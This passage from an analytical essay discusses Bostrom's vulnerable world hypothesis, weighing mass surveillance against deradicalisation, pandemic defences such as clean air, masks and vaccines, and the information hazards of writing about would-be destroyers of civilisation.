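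Missed attacks would be a bigger problem. If 8,000 people tried to use a weapon and the system stopped 99.9 per cent of them, eight would succeed. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but not eight releases of a disease that each killed billions. For the worst weapons, Bostrom therefore requires almost perfect reliability in every country. A government that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would endanger everyone else, and he compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates. He therefore pairs preventive policing with strong global governance, though he notes that a dominant superpower could also impose the system on everyone.

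Bostrom also doubts that governments could wait until the danger was obvious. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it for mass murder. Building a surveillance system takes years, so he considers having governments build one in advance and leave most of it switched off. He concedes that even an idle system would make oppression more likely.

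Without such a system, frightened governments might do something worse. Bostrom mentions locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after a few great cities had been ruined, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

### Objections to the Panopticon

Bostrom writes that he will say "almost nothing" about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, because people already know them well. He later lists several, but doesn't weigh them against the benefits. Despots could protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could impose its views on people who now find refuge in anonymity. Everyone might become blander and more guarded. A world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

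Bostrom's claim is also conditional. A reader commenting on the critical essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if there is something like a doomsday disease that needs to be released only once. Bostrom says the strength of the case for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that the world is vulnerable.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) thinks this treatment is lopsided. He argues that a scholar who looks for new benefits of stronger government should also look for new dangers, and that extreme but unlikely scenarios exist on both sides. He cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law". He also doubts that individuals are becoming more destructive, because nobody has shown him data with such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that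 one person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

The record gives Kelly some support. In 2015 the Germanwings co-pilot used an airliner to kill 149 other people within minutes. But in 2003 an arsonist killed 192 people on the underground in Daegu, South Korea, using fire, which ancient murderers also had. Hanson's point is a good reason to doubt that lone killers are already growing steadily more dangerous. It is weaker evidence about future inventions, since nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from a chart of explosions drawn in 1940.

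The international relations scholars Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the way researchers talk about security. They argue that it can lead to "pervasive planetary surveillance" and the pre-emptive policing of small acts everywhere, and they cite Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign of this so far. They define a threat as direct and looming, and a risk as only a condition that makes future harm possible. Governments have traditionally claimed exceptional powers in response to threats. If they can claim the same powers in response to risks, the emergency may never end, because something could always go wrong.

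Hobson and Corry also ask who would act in humanity's name. They fear it would be a "global security elite" within the existing international hierarchy, whose members would present their own interests as everyone's. This is a strong argument against trusting the people who would run a Panopticon, but Bostrom could accept all of it and still ask how else to stop someone with a doomsday disease.

The philosopher Michael Huemer looks for an alternative in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020). He is a libertarian who has argued for having no state, but he calls the danger from individuals an important argument against liberty that is hard to answer. He reasons that technology keeps becoming more powerful and cheaper to use, that people can nearly always turn it to bad ends, and that one person will eventually be able to destroy everything at little cost. He expects someone to do so the next day. He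 doubts that governments could restrict every dangerous technology, because nobody can foresee them all. He reluctantly considers monitoring everyone at all times, especially government officials. He then adds a fourth option, "A better alternative", leaves it blank, and asks his readers to fill it in.

One reader replied that states have been the most effective tool for destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but answered that crazy individuals are still a danger and that people need protection from both. Each kind of protection can weaken the other; for example, a state strong enough to stop every dangerous citizen would be very hard for its people to restrain.

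Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, rejects worldwide real-time surveillance under current conditions, partly because few people want a global catastrophe. Nielsen is also "extremely hesitant" about it, but wonders whether someone could design surveillance that protected freedom. He says Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet large technology companies have done people less harm than he would have predicted in 2000. He sees a lot of room for improvement because most surveillance bodies have little outside oversight and no competitors, and seldom share the work with people who have different motives. He calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance", where "provably" refers to very strong guarantees rather than mathematical proof.

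He leaves the design for later, and the comparison with Apple is of limited help because, as he says, the company has no power of life and death over him. A system that has to stop attacks needs armed people to act on what it detects, and those are the people its citizens would have to fear.

### Whether surveillance would create more enemies

Most writers in this debate take the apocalyptic residual as a given. The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, compares it to the richest 1 per cent, a group whose members change every year. He thinks researchers should ask which experiences turn someone into a would-be destroyer. His answer is totalitarianism, meaning both repressive governments and the ideologies behind them.

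Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution she sees Red Guards beat her father to death. She comes to despise humanity, and when a message arrives from another planet she invites its inhabitants to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism has radicalised a significant fraction of the residual in a similar way, and he fears a vicious circle:

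1. Totalitarian rule makes some people hate humanity.
2. Surveillance and global policing may grow, step by step, into totalitarian rule.
3. They may therefore increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation.
4. Those people make more surveillance seem necessary.

A novel is weak evidence for the first step, and this one also contains a counterexample. Ye's main ally is an American billionaire who turns against humanity because of his ecological beliefs. Ted Kaczynski, Guy Bartkus and the founders of R.I.S.E. all lived in a democracy too. But a totalitarian government would be unlikely to publicise such plots, so the lack of recorded cases under those governments proves little. Aum Shinrikyo also fits Ćirković's idea better than its Japanese setting suggests, because its members were isolated and kept watch on each other. The scientists who became murderers in the group were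 living in a small totalitarian society.

Even if he is right, surveillance could still reduce the danger on balance. Suppose it stops a share *s* of attackers but multiplies their number by *k*. Compared with a world without surveillance, the number who succeed changes by a factor of

k × (1 − s)

If surveillance stops half of all attacks, doubling the number of attackers cancels the benefit, but if it stops 99 per cent, the number would have to grow a hundredfold. The vicious circle is therefore most worrying when surveillance is harsh enough to make enemies but not effective enough to catch them. Ćirković himself accepts in a note that something like the Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky enough world.

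### What keeps people from killing

Ćirković would rather reduce the number of people who want civilisation destroyed, by limiting totalitarianism and deradicalising those who already want it. Nobody has tested a deradicalisation programme on such people because there are far too few of them, so the nearest evidence comes from people who planned smaller attacks.

Such people often tell somebody. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in 2014 and found that 64 per cent had told family or friends what they intended to do. In 2021 the US Secret Service examined 67 averted plots against American schools and found that friends and classmates most often saw or heard the warnings. Reporting a threat requires a listener who objects and trusts the authorities enough to call them, but it doesn't require cameras in every home. Kaczynski's brother reported him after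 nearly 18 years of bombings. Reporting works much less well inside a closed group, and Aum murdered Shuji Taguchi partly because he might talk.

Other programmes help people to leave violent movements. Horgan distinguishes disengagement (giving up violent activity) from deradicalisation (giving up the beliefs behind it). EXIT-Deutschland, a German organisation that helps neo-Nazis to leave the far right, has reported that about 3 per cent of those it helped went back. But everyone it helped had volunteered, and some might have left without help. In 2019 Usman Khan, a convicted terrorist who had been through rehabilitation programmes in Britain, killed two people at an event in London for former prisoners and the people who worked with them.

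The distinction between leaving a group and changing one's mind matters more as weapons become easier to use. A man who leaves his group but still hates everyone has lost the means to carry out an attack that takes a team, but if he can carry one out alone, he stays dangerous until he changes his mind.

Suicide prevention may reach a different set of people. The Violence Project found that about 70 per cent of the mass shooters in its database had been suicidal before or during the attack. Suicidal crises usually pass. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge, and about 94 per cent of them were still alive or had died of natural causes. If the wish to kill everyone else passes in the same way, helping someone through a crisis could remove the danger permanently. It would not stop someone like Asahara, who expected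 to survive. But prevention is worth funding even if it never stops a mass murderer, because hundreds of thousands of people die by suicide every year, nearly all of whom would never have hurt anyone else.

### When one person is enough

Bostrom objects to dissuasion because some weapons might need only one willing user in the world. No programme could be sure of reaching that person.

Dissuading would-be attackers helps when there are so few that there may be none, but when there are dozens, halving their number makes almost no difference.

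Ćirković gives two replies. The first is that having fewer attackers would at least delay an attack. If a successful attacker would otherwise appear every ten years on average, halving the rate would lengthen the average wait to twenty years, during which someone might develop a vaccine or a better way to control the weapon. The delay helps only if people use it to develop such defences.

His second reply is that even a Type-1 attack would probably require a minimum number of people working together. If so, making the motive rarer would reduce the risk more than proportionally. Suppose an attack needs five willing people. Halving the share of people with the motive makes it 32 times less likely that five randomly chosen people are all willing, because each is half as likely to be. But real groups don't form at random. People with rare beliefs look for each other online, and Aum found willing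 participants among followers who had joined to learn yoga.

The second reply also amounts to a prediction about technology, namely that weapons one person could use to end civilisation will probably never exist. Kallenborn and Ackerman's work makes that plausible for the near future. If such a weapon did appear and reached millions of people, dissuasion would probably only delay the disaster.

### Making civilisation harder to destroy

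Bostrom says that a vulnerability closes once people can prevent unacceptable damage at a reasonable cost. Defence has the advantage that nobody needs to know who the attacker is or what he wants. A respirator that keeps out a virus does so whether the virus came from a terrorist, a laboratory leak or a bat.

Early detection helps because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found 15 days sooner is one thirty-second of the size. Doctors usually notice a new disease only after patients fall ill, and they may mistake it for a familiar one. SecureBio sequences the genetic material in sewage and looks for anything spreading quickly, which could reveal an outbreak before hospitals fill up.

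Protective equipment and clean air slow an epidemic even if nobody has identified the microbe. An epidemic grows while each patient infects more than one other person on average, and shrinks when that number falls below one. If each patient would normally infect three people, cleaner indoor air that prevents 40 per cent of infections would reduce that number to 1.8, and masks that prevent half of the remaining infections would reduce it to 0.9, so the epidemic would shrink.

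| Measures | People each patient infects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Grows quickly |
| Cleaner air | 1.8 | Grows |
| Masks | 1.5 | Grows |
| Both | 0.9 | Shrinks |

Together the two measures end the epidemic, though neither is enough alone. If the disease normally spread from each patient to ten people, each patient would still infect three with both measures in place, so defenders would need much better equipment or a vaccine.

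Vaccines take longer. Moderna settled on its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, but regulators didn't authorise it until that December. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this gap to 100 days. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that meeting this target would have prevented another 8.3 million deaths from COVID-19.

Refuges are for cases where everything else fails. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa kept ships and travellers away, and no one there died in the influenza pandemic. Neighbouring Western Samoa let in an infected ship and lost more than a fifth of its people. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked islands by how well they could survive an extreme pandemic, and placed Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest. Survivors there could prevent extinction, but if a disease killed most other people, the death toll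 would still be far above Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. Ćirković thinks settling space would be the best protection against nearly all such catastrophes, but accepts that it is a long way off. Huemer expects people to be able to destroy a planet well before they can settle another.

Defence can also reduce the harm from attacks it doesn't prevent. If civilisation would collapse after 12 releases of a disease that each killed 100 million people, cutting the deaths from each release by nine-tenths would raise the number of releases needed to 120. Someone who wants everyone dead may also lose interest in a weapon that is unlikely to kill everyone.

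### Where defence falls behind

Huemer calls defence "a losing game" because destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. He cites a Cold War warning to the Soviet Union from Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary. If the Soviets built a system to shoot down missiles, the Americans would build more missiles, which cost less than the means to stop them.

In biology the costs may favour the defender more. An attacker's disease spreads by itself, but so does the knowledge of how to treat it, and one vaccine design can protect billions of people against everyone who uses the same microbe. Defenders still have to prepare for many possible diseases while an attacker needs only one, and some are very hard to defend against. HIV still has no vaccine more than 40 years after scientists identified it. A vaccine also protects nobody until factories produce it and people agree to take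 it. Broad defences such as clean air and good masks partly answer Huemer's worry about unforeseen threats, but they work only against airborne diseases.

Some defensive work creates new dangers. Scientists who develop vaccines may have to handle the microbes they want to protect people from, and Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax attacks, was a vaccine researcher. Nielsen also feels uneasy about answering every technological danger with more technology, because each new technology shifts power to the people who build and understand it.

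### The hazards of the subject

Warnings can be information hazards, which are risks that arise when true information spreads. In a 1999 memo about chemical and biological weapons, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had become aware of them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. The group then started its own programme, which is not known to have produced a usable biological weapon.

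Nielsen compares this effect to folk tales in which someone summons a demon by saying its name. He thinks early warnings about artificial intelligence inspired several people who wanted power to found what became the leading AI companies. Ćirković's other proposal, a map of all possible technologies that would show where the dangerous ones lie, has the same problem. Such a map could help governments avoid disasters, but it could also help attackers choose which disaster to cause.

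Torres discussed this problem in a 2018 article, *Agential risks and information hazards: An unavoidable but dangerous topic?* The topic is arguably unavoidable because nobody can estimate the risk while ignoring the people who might cause it. How dangerous it is depends on what writers discuss. Technical instructions increase what an attacker can do. Discussing an attacker's motives doesn't, but it might give a reader the idea of attacking, or convince a lonely reader that others share his wish.

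Research on imitation gives some reason for concern. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found in 2020 that suicides rose by about 13 per cent after news reports of a celebrity's suicide. Sherry Towers and colleagues estimated in 2015 that each mass killing with a gun in the United States inspired an average of 0.3 more. If those inspired others at the same rate, every 10 mass killings would lead to about four more. Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek found no such short-term contagion in 2018, so the effect on mass murder remains uncertain. All of these studies concern vivid news stories about real deaths. An analysis that describes plotters as failures, omits their methods and doesn't glamorise them is probably much less likely to inspire anyone.

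Closing down discussion also has drawbacks. Reddit banned a forum for efilists after the Palm Springs bombing. The ban may have kept some readers from a harmful idea, but it also removed a place where other members could argue with a would-be attacker or report him.

Describing the motive can also harm people who don't have it. Severe mental illness is far more common than the wish to kill everyone, and the American researcher Jeffrey Swanson estimates that curing it entirely would reduce violence in the United States by only about 4 per cent. A person with psychosis who expects others to treat him as a potential mass murderer has a reason to hide his symptoms, as the Germanwings co-pilot hid his.

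Environmentalists and antinatalists face a similar problem. In 2020 counter-terrorism police in south-east England withdrew a guide to extremist ideologies after the *Guardian* revealed that it listed Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement committed to non-violence, alongside neo-Nazis. The police called the listing an error of judgement. Members of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement also reject violence, and they are among the people most likely to meet someone who wants humanity to die out and is willing to use violence to bring that about. If they expect the police to treat them as suspects, they will be less willing to report such a person.
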